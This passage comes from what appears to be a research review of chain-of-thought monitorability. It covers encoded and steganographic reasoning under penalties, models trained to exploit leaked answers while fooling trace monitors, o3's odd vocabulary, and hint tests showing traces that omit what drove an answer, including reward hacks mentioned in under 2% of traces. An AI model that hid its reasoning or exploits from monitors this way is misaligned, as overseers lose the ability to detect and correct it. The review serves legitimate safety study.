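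Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, came closer to this with models that had learned to track a changing value in coded text. They corrupted one value in the code and looked at what followed. Beyond the first three or four positions, none of the successful models recovered the correct sequence. Most carried the error forward, as one would expect if they were using the values they had already written, while the others produced values that fit neither the correct sequence nor the corrupted one.

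Such interventions are needed because a model can write a useless trace and still answer correctly. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on arithmetic problems paired with traces from unrelated problems. The models still solved 82% of new problems of the kind they had trained on, though none of their traces was valid. The content of the trace mattered much more on longer problems. The models solved nearly all problems with up to four operations but only about 20% of those with fifteen, while a model trained on correct traces solved 99% of the fifteen-operation problems.

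This also limits what the coin-flip task can show about stronger models. A transformer can in principle work out the coin's final side without writing down the intermediate ones, and Schulz and colleagues report that current frontier models nearly manage this over ten steps. With 24 steps, GPT-5.5 did no better than chance when it didn't write them down. For a harder test, the researchers used a version of the five-cup game described earlier.

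The model must also need the trace for the penalized content, not just for another part of the problem. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, give the example of a medical diagnosis in which a model might need written steps to convert laboratory values but take the patient's age into account without writing anything. They found that the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that a model would give less than 1% of the time without a trace, yet the traces almost never mentioned this influence. A penalty on mentioning it would have had almost nothing to remove, and the model would have needed no code to get around it. The coin-flip penalty, by contrast, fell on the running result, which the model needed for the next step.

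### Names that training never penalized

In the theory-of-mind task, Skaf and colleagues penalized some names during training and then tested the model on others. The model replaced the new names too, so it had learned a general way of replacing names rather than a substitute for each penalized name. Training could therefore also remove related words that a developer had left unpenalized in order to monitor the behavior.

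Names are easy to replace, however, because the answer to such a question doesn't depend on what a character is called. Any label that distinguishes the characters will do. The result does not show that a model would find substitutes as easily for a whole class of words whose meanings matter to the reasoning.

A post from May 2026 shows that the effect of a penalty can also spread to new tasks. In *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks*, Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to exploit leaked information in multiple-choice questions, and penalized traces that revealed the exploit. On types of question held out of training, the models still exploited the leak, but a monitor flagged almost none of their traces. The charts show the clearest of four runs. Because these models could exploit the leak without writing about it, the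 post shows that omitting the exploit from the trace can generalize, but doesn't show that describing it in code can.

### Stronger readers and larger models

A fixed list of strings is about the weakest possible monitor. A person who knew the coin-flip task would see a numbered list of flips with a letter beside each, and could probably work out what the letters meant from a few examples. One reader of the companion post suggested that two recurring letters might be the initials of "same" and "different". According to the post, the multiplication and logic results fall short of true encoding, because the model kept relying on the ordinary meaning of its words.

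Schulz and colleagues likewise describe the traces in the study as still legible. They use the term "steganographic reasoning" only for working through one problem in text that appears to be about another. An obvious code can alert a monitor that something is wrong, even if the monitor can't read it.

Attempts to train models to produce reasoning that better readers can't follow have mostly failed. In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, from October 2025, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned rewards for solving math problems correctly and for reasoning that a language model judged unreadable. With a weak judge, it learned to put a long stretch of nonsense before ordinary reasoning. With a stronger judge, it never learned to produce reasoning that was both unreadable and useful, even after about a billion tokens of training. The post lists the weak model and the small scale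 of training as limitations.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports five runs in which the model had an incentive to fool a monitor while solving a task. In one run, the model fooled the monitor but failed the task, and in another it gave up on fooling the monitor. In the other three, it partly succeeded at both by leaving some things out and weakly disguising others.

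As of October 2026, no other group seems to have published a direct repeat of the string-penalty experiment. Schulz and colleagues did the closest follow-up, but they did not penalize strings, they usually gave the model a code to use, and they looked at its visible output with the chain of thought turned off. In their reinforcement learning runs, a 35-billion-parameter model learned to reason in an open code almost immediately. When it had to hide the same kind of reasoning inside an answer to a different question, it got only 69% of the hidden values right after 760 training steps, compared with 50% by chance.

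The exception was a packing problem in which the model tries out several combinations of items in its visible answer. Which combinations it tries hardly matters, so it can use the choice to encode hidden information. On this problem, the same model learned to hide its reasoning within about 20 steps when it was rewarded for each correctly encoded value. When it was rewarded only for the final answer to the hidden problem, it stayed at chance, but a model with 397 billion parameters reached 100% by step 30. Both models were given the code in the prompt, so the larger model learned to use a code but did not invent one.

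This makes it risky to assume that larger models will find encoded reasoning as difficult as the small ones did. The companion post mentions a few quick coin-flip runs in which a 7-billion-parameter model gave much the same results as the 3-billion one, but that range of sizes is narrow. Frontier training also uses far more samples, which gives a model more chances to find a working substitute. Schulz and colleagues point out that real agents' transcripts are full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names, and recommend that monitors look closely at these.

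## Reasoning that drifts from ordinary language when only answers are rewarded

A chain of thought can become hard to read even when training never penalizes anything in it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Nobody graded its chains of thought, and it began to mix English and Chinese within a single one.

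### A reward for staying in one language

Developers often train a model on worked examples before they start reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, R1-Zero earned equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning between two markers. During training, its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek also found that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. It attributes the mixing to the underlying model's training on text in several languages, mainly English and Chinese.

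For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the trace}}$$

The language reward puts direct pressure on the trace, because DeepSeek computed it from the trace and added it to the other rewards. If a correct answer is worth 1, having 50 words in the wrong language in a 1,000-word trace lowers the reward by 0.05. Switching languages would still raise the average reward if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points. The pressure is stronger than this suggests on easy problems, because DeepSeek's training algorithm compares 16 attempts at the same problem and divides the differences in reward by their spread. When all 16 are correct, their rewards differ almost entirely because of the share of words in the right language,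 so even a small difference in that share can cause a large update.

DeepSeek measured the effect of the language reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model's traces became steadily less consistent in language, while with it they stayed stable. The model did about equally well in mathematics either way, but slightly worse at coding with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable traces. This small loss came from putting pressure on the trace, unlike the monitorability tax that Baker and colleagues describe, which is the performance a developer gives up by leaving the trace alone.

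The formula measures only which language the words are in, so a trace of unrelated English words would earn a full score. DeepSeek also made R1's traces readable in other ways. Before reinforcement learning, it trained the model on thousands of examples in a conversational style. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's reasoning, notes that these included R1-Zero traces that human annotators had filtered and corrected. Later, DeepSeek collected more examples from the partly trained model and discarded those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning. In the last stage of training, it applied a safety reward to the whole response, including the chain of thought. R1's traces are therefore weak evidence of what an outcome reward does on its own.

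The language mixing may have been useful. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese model that switched languages in 77% of its answers to mathematics problems in Chinese but in under 1% of its answers to the same problems in English. When they blocked English words on the Chinese problems, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the same restriction improved accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. Blocking words also forces a model away from the text it would normally write, which may account for some of the loss in the first test.

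Li and colleagues also followed a smaller model through reinforcement learning. It mixed languages more as training went on, and its attempts that mixed languages tended to do better than its other attempts at the same problem. Training would then reinforce the mixing whether or not it had caused the success. Some switches have an obvious use. For example, QwQ wrote the English word "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence. The English word takes one token, while the two usual Chinese terms each take two and are more ambiguous.

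One of their results conflicts with DeepSeek's account. In their tests, R1-Zero switched languages on 11% of the Chinese problems and R1 on 27%, although only R1 had received the language reward. They suggest this may be because their sampling method always took the most probable token.

### The vocabulary of o3

The English in the traces of OpenAI's o3 is odder than anything reported from R1-Zero. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, documented this language with OpenAI in a September 2025 study. The study was about training models not to scheme, meaning not to covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. The researchers looked for words that were far more common in o3's traces than in ordinary web text. A reader's comment on the blog post *The unintelligibility is ours*, which is about unreadable reasoning, cites their finding that "overshadow" appeared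 up to 60,000 times as often as in web text. The odd words were more common when o3 answered science questions than in the tests for scheming, so they are not a vocabulary specific to deception.

Some uses are close to normal English, as in a passage in one trace about whether monitors "can inspect vantage of conversation." Others appear meaningless, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions."

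In March 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. It examines a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. The words "watchers," "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare in the early traces but became more common during this stretch, and they referred more often to whatever might be grading or overseeing the model from outside the task. The researchers had to read many traces closely to notice this, because these words don't stand out the way "disclaim" does.

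o3 used the name "Redwood", which presumably comes from Redwood Research, loosely for various things to do with deception, evaluation or alignment. It sometimes used the name when recalling similar tasks that may never have existed. METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, found that GPT-5 sometimes recognized a test but wrongly attributed it to groups such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that GPT-5 may not really have mistaken the source, because it seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation.

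People could therefore work out roughly what many of the words referred to from context. A monitor with a fixed glossary would have more trouble, because the same word meant different things at different points in training. The counts show how o3 used the words but not whether its reasoning depended on them. If "the grader" would have worked just as well as "watchers," the reward would not have favored either word.

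In a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, Schoen attributes the repetitive strings almost entirely to later safety training, which included training o3 directly on example traces. These strings, the ones people quote most often, may therefore have little to do with outcome reward. The gradual changes of meaning are better evidence of its effects because they appeared before the safety training. But they come from a single developer's model, whose full training recipe is not public.

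### A study of illegible traces and a faulty host

Arun Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* seemed to show that the problem extended well beyond OpenAI's models. Jose gave several reasoning models difficult science questions and had GPT-4o score how illegible their traces were. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78, while smaller models trained on R1's traces averaged about 3.3. According to the paper, 29% of R1's traces scored above 7, and the worst were strings of unrelated words and fragments.

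The R1 result did not replicate when a different company hosted the model. Jose had used R1 through an outside host, Targon. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist suspected that Targon had set the model up incorrectly, and describes a repeat of the experiment in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. The repeat used the same code and questions and changed only the host, to Novita. R1 again answered 100 questions three times each, without seeing the multiple-choice options. Its average score was about 2.3, and no trace scored above 5.

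The new host's version of R1 was also more accurate. It was wrong 29% of the time, compared with 40% for the original. On the questions whose original traces were most illegible, the new version was wrong 48% of the time and the original 78%. Part of this second gap may come from selecting questions on which the first host had done badly, but that selection doesn't affect the gap across all the questions. Numerical precision is unlikely to explain the differences between the versions, because both hosts appear to have stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision.

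Jose replied that he found this convincing. He said that bad hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper did not support some of its claims. He also mentioned feedback that GPT-4o had given some legible traces inflated scores because they were hard to follow. The paper can't be used to estimate how often R1 writes nonsense. Its figures for R1-Zero and QwQ are also doubtful until someone checks them on a host known to run the models properly, although Jose thinks the QwQ results depend less on the host.

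For the paper, Jose had also tested whether the illegible text helped, by drawing 100 samples for each of 100 questions and comparing the legible traces with the illegible ones. Legibility had very little correlation with correctness overall, though on many individual questions the more legible traces did clearly better or clearly worse. He still finds it interesting that the models seemed to get some use out of the illegible parts. But the hosting problem makes this hard to rely on, because a badly configured model might produce nonsense at random and recover from it.

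Jose and nostalgebraist agree that illegible text may be worse than the readable reasoning the model could have written and still be better than no text at all. Comparing the two hosts can only show that readable reasoning did better. Someone would have to remove the illegible text and see how the answers changed to find out whether it helped at all.

### Shorthand, leftovers or extra computation

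Unreadable text in a chain of thought could be shorthand that holds information for later steps more briefly or precisely than ordinary prose. It could be text that does nothing but that training never removed. It could also carry no meaning but still give the model extra computation, since even a meaningless token adds another pass through its layers.

Empty text can't hold intermediate results, though, because it stays the same whatever the model has worked out. It might help a model check many possibilities at once, but not follow the ball in the five-cup game.

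An experimenter could tell the explanations apart by deleting the unreadable text before the model answers and, in a separate test, replacing it with filler of the same length.

| What the unreadable text is | Accuracy after deleting it | Accuracy after replacing it with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Useful shorthand | Falls | Falls |
| Leftover text | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Extra computation | Falls | Stays the same |

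If the text is shorthand, replacing it with a correct translation into plain English should restore the model's accuracy, which would also test whether people have understood the text. All these edits produce traces unlike those the model normally writes, which alone could lower accuracy. A fair test would therefore make similar edits to harmless, readable remarks for comparison.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes a related measurement, which cuts a trace off at different points and records how much the model's probabilities for each answer depend on the remaining text. An experimenter could compare the probabilities just before and just after a stretch of odd text. If they didn't change, the stretch would be more likely to be leftover, though a later step could still use something in it. The paper also finds that outcome reward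 alone does not ensure that the answer depends on the trace at all. On tasks where it doesn't, even a perfectly readable trace would look like leftover text on this test.

Small models have produced leftover text under artificial conditions. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics while sampling its tokens at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more common. In several runs, the model's traces filled with website code and fragments of many languages, yet its accuracy held steady or improved. The steps needed for the answer remained in plain English, and the model seems to have learned to ignore the nonsense between them.

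The high temperature put much of this text into the traces, and training just didn't remove it. But on a larger set of problems, models trained this way still wrote some nonsense at a normal temperature. The experiment shows that useless text can persist for a long time during training when it doesn't lower the reward.

The same researchers tried to produce useful shorthand by rewarding a 7-billion-parameter model for keeping close to a token budget. With a budget of 50 tokens for every problem, the model learned to hit 50 almost exactly and mostly stopped doing useful calculation. When they lowered the budget gradually, accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, and the reasoning was still generally legible. They found no good example of a compressed trace that still worked but was unreadable to people. They think larger models or better reward functions might give a different result.

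Text can also look like shorthand without saving tokens. *The unintelligibility is ours* examines DeepSeek V3.2, a later model whose training included both a length penalty and a language-consistency reward, on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As its traces go on, the model drops verbs and spaces and abbreviates the names. But the abbreviation "Dg" takes two tokens, while "Dog" takes one. A passage that took 92 tokens in this style took 89 with the words written in full.

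The post argues that the model is imitating the hurried notes that people write. One trace contains a Chinese phrase with a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a common slip for people who type Chinese by sound. A model inventing its own efficient code would have no reason to make this mistake. Imitation explains where the style came from, but reasoning written in that style can still include steps that the answer depends on. Li and colleagues' experiment with blocked words suggests that some language mixing includes such steps.

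Leftover text seems the most likely explanation for o3's strings of repeated words. In one trace from an OpenAI model, the same 14-word phrase appears 14 times in a row. The repetition might give the model extra computation, but it would be a very inefficient way to do so. Words like "watchers" differ because they refer to something, and o3's later reasoning may use their meaning. OpenAI's counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Deletion and replacement tests could help, but nobody has published them for o3's vocabulary, and outsiders can't easily run them because OpenAI doesn't release o3's weights or raw traces.

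### Whether newer models are easier to read

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, reports Apollo Research's finding that about 0.55% of this coding model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. That is roughly 34 times the share, though still only about one token in 180. According to Apollo, the foreign words often made sense in context and were more frequent when the model got stuck repeating itself.

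Other signs of a change at OpenAI are anecdotal. Excerpts that METR published from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain some of the same odd words as o3's traces, while two published traces from GPT-5.2 don't. Participants in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* guessed that OpenAI may have used traces from earlier models to start training later ones, which would pass on the vocabulary.

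In the same discussion, nostalgebraist says that o3 is the exception. In his experience, models from Google, xAI and several Chinese developers write much more ordinary English than o3, including some that are more capable and probably had more reinforcement learning. On this view, a model's starting point matters a great deal, and capability doesn't require strange text. Schoen objects that most of these developers don't disclose what pressure they put on their models' traces. An unusually tidy trace is then a reason to suspect that training made it tidy, as it did with R1. Anthropic accidentally exposed some traces from several of its models to graders, so the readable English of those models can't settle the question either.

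nostalgebraist replies that Schoen's position is hard to test if illegible traces count for it and legible ones can always be put down to hidden pressure. That is a fair criticism of the argument, but Schoen is right that finished models are poor evidence when their training is unknown. The runs with a known history, such as R1-Zero and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model without the language reward, show some drift under outcome reward. In both, the drift that DeepSeek measured or described was mainly a mixture of two human languages, which a bilingual reader or another language model can follow.

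Readable wording also doesn't guarantee that a weaker reader can use a trace. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether small models could finish a problem when given the opening part of a stronger model's trace. They used about 84,000 traces from 12 open models, with many cut-off points. More accurate models tended to write slightly less helpful traces (correlation −0.39). The most accurate, gpt-oss-120b, ranked eleventh out of twelve for helpfulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the four most accurate, ranked first, so a capable model can still write out enough for a much weaker one to follow.

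A low score in this test may mean only that the stronger model left out steps it didn't need to write down. A monitor would have the same difficulty with those gaps, even if the text around them were ordinary English. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) warns against a different mistake, assuming that a readable trace shows how the model actually reached its answer.

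## Reasoning that justifies an answer reached some other way

A readable trace can give reasons that had little influence on the answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that biases planted in a prompt could change a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. After safety researchers began to rely on the traces of reasoning models, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Many later studies use a version of their method.

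### Planting a hint and checking the trace

The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option from the one it chose, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint presumably caused the switch. A judge, usually another language model, then checks the chain of thought for an acknowledgment of the hint. The score is the percentage of switches in which the model acknowledged the hint. If a model switches to the hinted option on 200 of 1,000 questions and acknowledges the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, it scores 25%.

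Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint: someone's opinion, a claim that the model had already given a certain answer, a visual pattern, an answer key in the question's metadata, information about how the grader worked, and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorized access. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time overall and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than traces that mentioned it, so the models were not simply omitting it to be brief.

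Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The rates at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the hosted model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment in the judging.

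Two methods of judging the same traces also gave different results. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace depended on the hint. In the other, a program first searched for telltale words such as "professor", and three other models judged only the traces without any.

| Kind of hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
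| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Information about the grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By one method, an expert's opinion was the hint that models left out second most often, but by the word search they almost never left it out. The word search counts any mention, even when the model disagrees with the professor, so its 97.3% is probably too high. Young did not check either method against human labels. Each model is also scored only on the answers it switched, which weakens the comparison between models. MiniMax-M2.5 switched to the hinted option in 20% of cases and Qwen3.5-27B in 45%, so their scores come from different sets of questions.

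The test also assumes that the hint caused every switch. A model that gives two answers similar probability may switch between them even without a hint. *CRoS* (2026), which uses the hint test to evaluate faithfulness, reduces this problem by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly without a hint and planting hints to wrong answers. Its questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

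Models mention hints far more often in their traces than in their answers. Using a rough keyword count, Young found mentions in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 answers that followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of these cases, the model mentioned the hint only in the trace, in 0.5% only in the answer, and in 11.8% in neither. Someone who reads only the answer will often see a justification that omits the hint, even though the trace mentions it.

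### Leaving out a reason without hiding it

A model can leave a hint out of its trace without concealing anything. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a short text can't describe everything in a computation spread across a whole network, so a trace that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete without being false.

The researchers tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. By the usual hint test, at least 80% of the traces behind switched answers were unfaithful. But when the researchers replaced such traces with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases depending on the model and kind of hint. In those cases, the answer depended on the trace even though the trace left out the hint. In the other cases, at least 40%, the model gave the same answer without the trace, as expected if the trace was only a justification.

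Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each question 128 times to see whether a hint missing from one trace would appear in another. They calculated the chance that at least one of k traces leading to the hinted answer would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. For hints in the metadata or marked with black squares, more samples made little difference.

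These results don't show that the traces were merely incomplete. If a model mentions the hint in 13% of its traces, at random, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces is

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

so a model can score nearly 0.9 while leaving the hint out of most of its traces. Zaman and Srivastava argue that random mentions would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. But if a model mentions a certain kind in only one trace in 1,000, the chance is still under 2% at k = 16, and the curve looks flat. In any case, a monitor usually has one trace to read, so the rate for a single trace matters most. The measured rates are also uncertain because, in the researchers' own check, their judge found only 31% of the traces that acknowledged a hint.

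Their causal analysis addresses more directly whether the text affects the answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after prompt x and trace c. Let x_h be the same prompt with the hint added, and c_h the trace that the model writes after reading it. Averaged over many questions, the two effects are

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

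To measure the direct effect, the experimenter adds the hint to the prompt but keeps the trace that the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter removes the hint but keeps the trace that the model wrote with it. Zaman and Srivastava measured both effects for traces that never mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, all three small models showed an indirect effect, so the trace carried part of the hint's influence. When the hint was metadata that states the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, and Zaman and Srivastava think this kind of hint encourages justification after the fact. For Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, meaning that the trace written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely once the hint was removed.

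An indirect effect shows that the reasoning text can change the answer, but the text may still be a justification for an answer chosen in advance. A persuasive justification would also sway a model that had never seen the hint.

The post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a model may arrive at its answer while writing a trace, rather than choosing it in advance. As it writes, the model makes many small choices, such as which of a patient's symptoms to weigh more heavily. A hint can nudge these choices in one direction and still leave a plausible argument without obvious logical gaps. According to the post, this could lead to some harmful behavior but would not be enough for complex scheming.

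### Hints that a model can use without writing

A model that reads "the answer is A" can answer A without writing any reasoning, so it has no need to mention the hint. In METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the model has to work to understand the hint. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten, along with a hint to the answer. The problems were not multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint.

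The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a record of a software change that gave the expected answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of placeholder Latin. For each clue, they estimated the probability the model gave to the right solution when it could not write a trace. The probability was at least 99% for the simple clues taken from Anthropic's tests. They classed a clue as requiring a trace if the probability was 1% or less.

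Among 21,272 runs with clues that required a trace, METR found only three in which a model may have neither shown its main steps nor mentioned that it was using a clue. This standard is fairly lenient, because a trace would pass if the model wrote that it had dreamed of a calculation and then worked through the steps in the clue. When METR checked only whether models mentioned the clue, they did not reliably do so, even when the clue was difficult. A trace can therefore contain the working that the model needed and still give a false account of where that working came from.

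METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the problem, the trace and the answer, and judge whether the model had used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. When the clue required no trace, it still identified about 99% of the runs that used it. The models normally ignored many of the clues, so METR wrote a prompt to make them use the clues. METR acknowledges that this prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often.

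If a hint leads a model to recommend the wrong treatment and the trace contains only a plausible medical argument, a monitor that trusts the argument will be misled whether the model concealed the hint, left it out for brevity or was nudged by it. METR's results show that an omission does not always mislead a monitor, but the problems METR used were too hard for the models to solve, so the models would have had trouble writing a convincing solution. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question is much easier to justify because a model can usually find something sensible to write in its favor.

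### Working out an answer that is already settled

A trace can also mislead a reader when no one has planted a hint. In performative reasoning, a model writes as though it were still working out an answer it has already settled on. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b by comparing three ways of predicting each model's final answer partway through its trace.

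One prediction came from trained probes, small programs that read the model's activations and estimate which of the four options it will choose. Another came from cutting the trace off and making the model answer at once. The last came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the same unfinished trace and asked whether the model had committed to an option. This monitor could decline to name one, which made it less likely to solve the question itself. If the probes or the forced answers are right much earlier than the monitor, the model could have given its answer before the text showed it.

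The researchers used questions from MMLU, most of which a model can answer by recalling facts, and graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, which usually take several steps of reasoning. On MMLU, the probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA, the accuracy of all three started near chance and improved more gradually.

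Boppana and colleagues scored the difference in how fast the methods' accuracy rose over the trace. A score near zero means that the methods' accuracy rose at similar rates, so the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model reached it.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
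| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The gap almost disappears on the harder questions for R1 but only falls by about half for gpt-oss-120b, so the trace can still lag behind the model on hard questions. Difficulty also depends on the model. On MMLU, smaller models trained on R1's traces had a smaller gap than R1, probably because they knew fewer of the answers at the start.

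On an MMLU question about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe gave R1's final answer a probability above 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's estimate stayed the same. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe initially rated one answer most likely. R1 then identified a difference between two versions of the language and corrected itself in the trace, and the probe's estimate changed at about the same time.

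Much of the text on easy questions seems to have been unnecessary. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it kept 97% of its original accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens. But "performative" may be too strong for some of these traces. A student who is fairly sure of B may still check the other options, and would write much the same thing. The monitor would lag behind the student too, since it detects only a commitment, which the student hasn't made yet. The measurements show that the text did not reveal how confident the model was, but they don't show that the model was pretending.

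Changes of mind in the text were mostly genuine. Boppana and colleagues counted the steps where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realization. These occurred about 2 times per 100 steps in traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, compared with 4.5 in other traces. A monitor can therefore treat a correction as some evidence that the model was uncertain, but not as a sign of exactly when the model changed its mind, because the timing varied between models and sets of questions.

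### Correct answers with invalid steps

It is hard to check automatically whether reasoning steps written in ordinary prose support the answer. Puduppully and colleagues used artificial arithmetic problems in which a program can determine which quantities each step should use. Their study included the models trained on unrelated traces, described earlier. They also trained a 124-million-parameter model only on correct traces with no unnecessary steps. They used no monitor, penalty or reinforcement learning.

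The training problems had up to 15 operations. On new problems with 15 operations, the model answered 98.8% correctly, and only 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. That share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. Accuracy had fallen to 58% at 23 operations. The longer problems were both harder and unlike anything the model had trained on, so the study can't separate the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity.

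On problems with 23 operations, just over half of the invalid traces that accompanied correct answers would have looked fine to a reader who didn't compare them with the problem. These traces defined every quantity before using it, and their arithmetic was right, but at least one step used the wrong quantity. Nearly all of the others were traces that the program could not parse.

A wrong step doesn't mean that the model got its answer from somewhere else. If two quantities both equal 21, a step that uses the wrong one is invalid but still gives the right result. Some answers are also right by luck, since every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22 and always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time. At 23 operations, about 2,470 of the 4,096 attempts lacked a valid trace, a correct answer, or both. Of these, 750 (30%) still had correct answers, about twice the rate that always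 answering zero would achieve.

An invalid trace can also be useful. In another version of the experiment, the researchers scrambled the tokens in the first 30% of the sentences in each training trace. The resulting model never wrote a valid trace, but it solved 75% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without any trace. Whether a trace is valid is therefore a separate question from whether the model needs it. Puduppully and colleagues note that they did not measure faithfulness and that results from such small models can't be applied directly to frontier systems.

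Larger models also reach answers through steps that don't follow. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined clearly illogical shortcuts on questions without planted hints. The researchers then tested whether models could recognize the errors by showing them their own reasoning in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, marked a step as illogical in all 13 cases where a person had confirmed an error. The researchers take this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of such errors. This is weak evidence, because Claude also raised 40 false alarms in the same set of 69 questions, so it may have caught the real errors only because it objected to most of the reasoning it read.

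### What training adds

The tests on finished models show that traces can justify answers reached another way, but not that reinforcement learning gave them this role. Neither Young nor Boppana and colleagues compared their models with versions from before that training, and the invalid traces in the arithmetic study appeared without any reward. Boppana and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a reason why outcome reward might leave performative text in place. This reward gives a model reason to keep its trace relevant and mostly true, but no reason to be brief or to reveal its answer early.

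Chen and colleagues followed models through training. According to Young, more outcome-based reinforcement learning at first made the models acknowledge hints modestly more often, but the gains then leveled off. Outcome reward therefore didn't create the omissions in this test, but it reduced them only slightly.

The result was different when following the hint was itself a reward hack. Reinforcement learning made the models use the hints more, but they mentioned doing so in their traces in fewer than 2% of cases, even though the reward didn't depend on the traces. By contrast, the baseline agent that Baker and colleagues trained with outcome reward wrote openly about its cheating. The difference may be because tampering with tests takes several actions, which the agent tends to plan in writing, while copying a hinted answer takes none.

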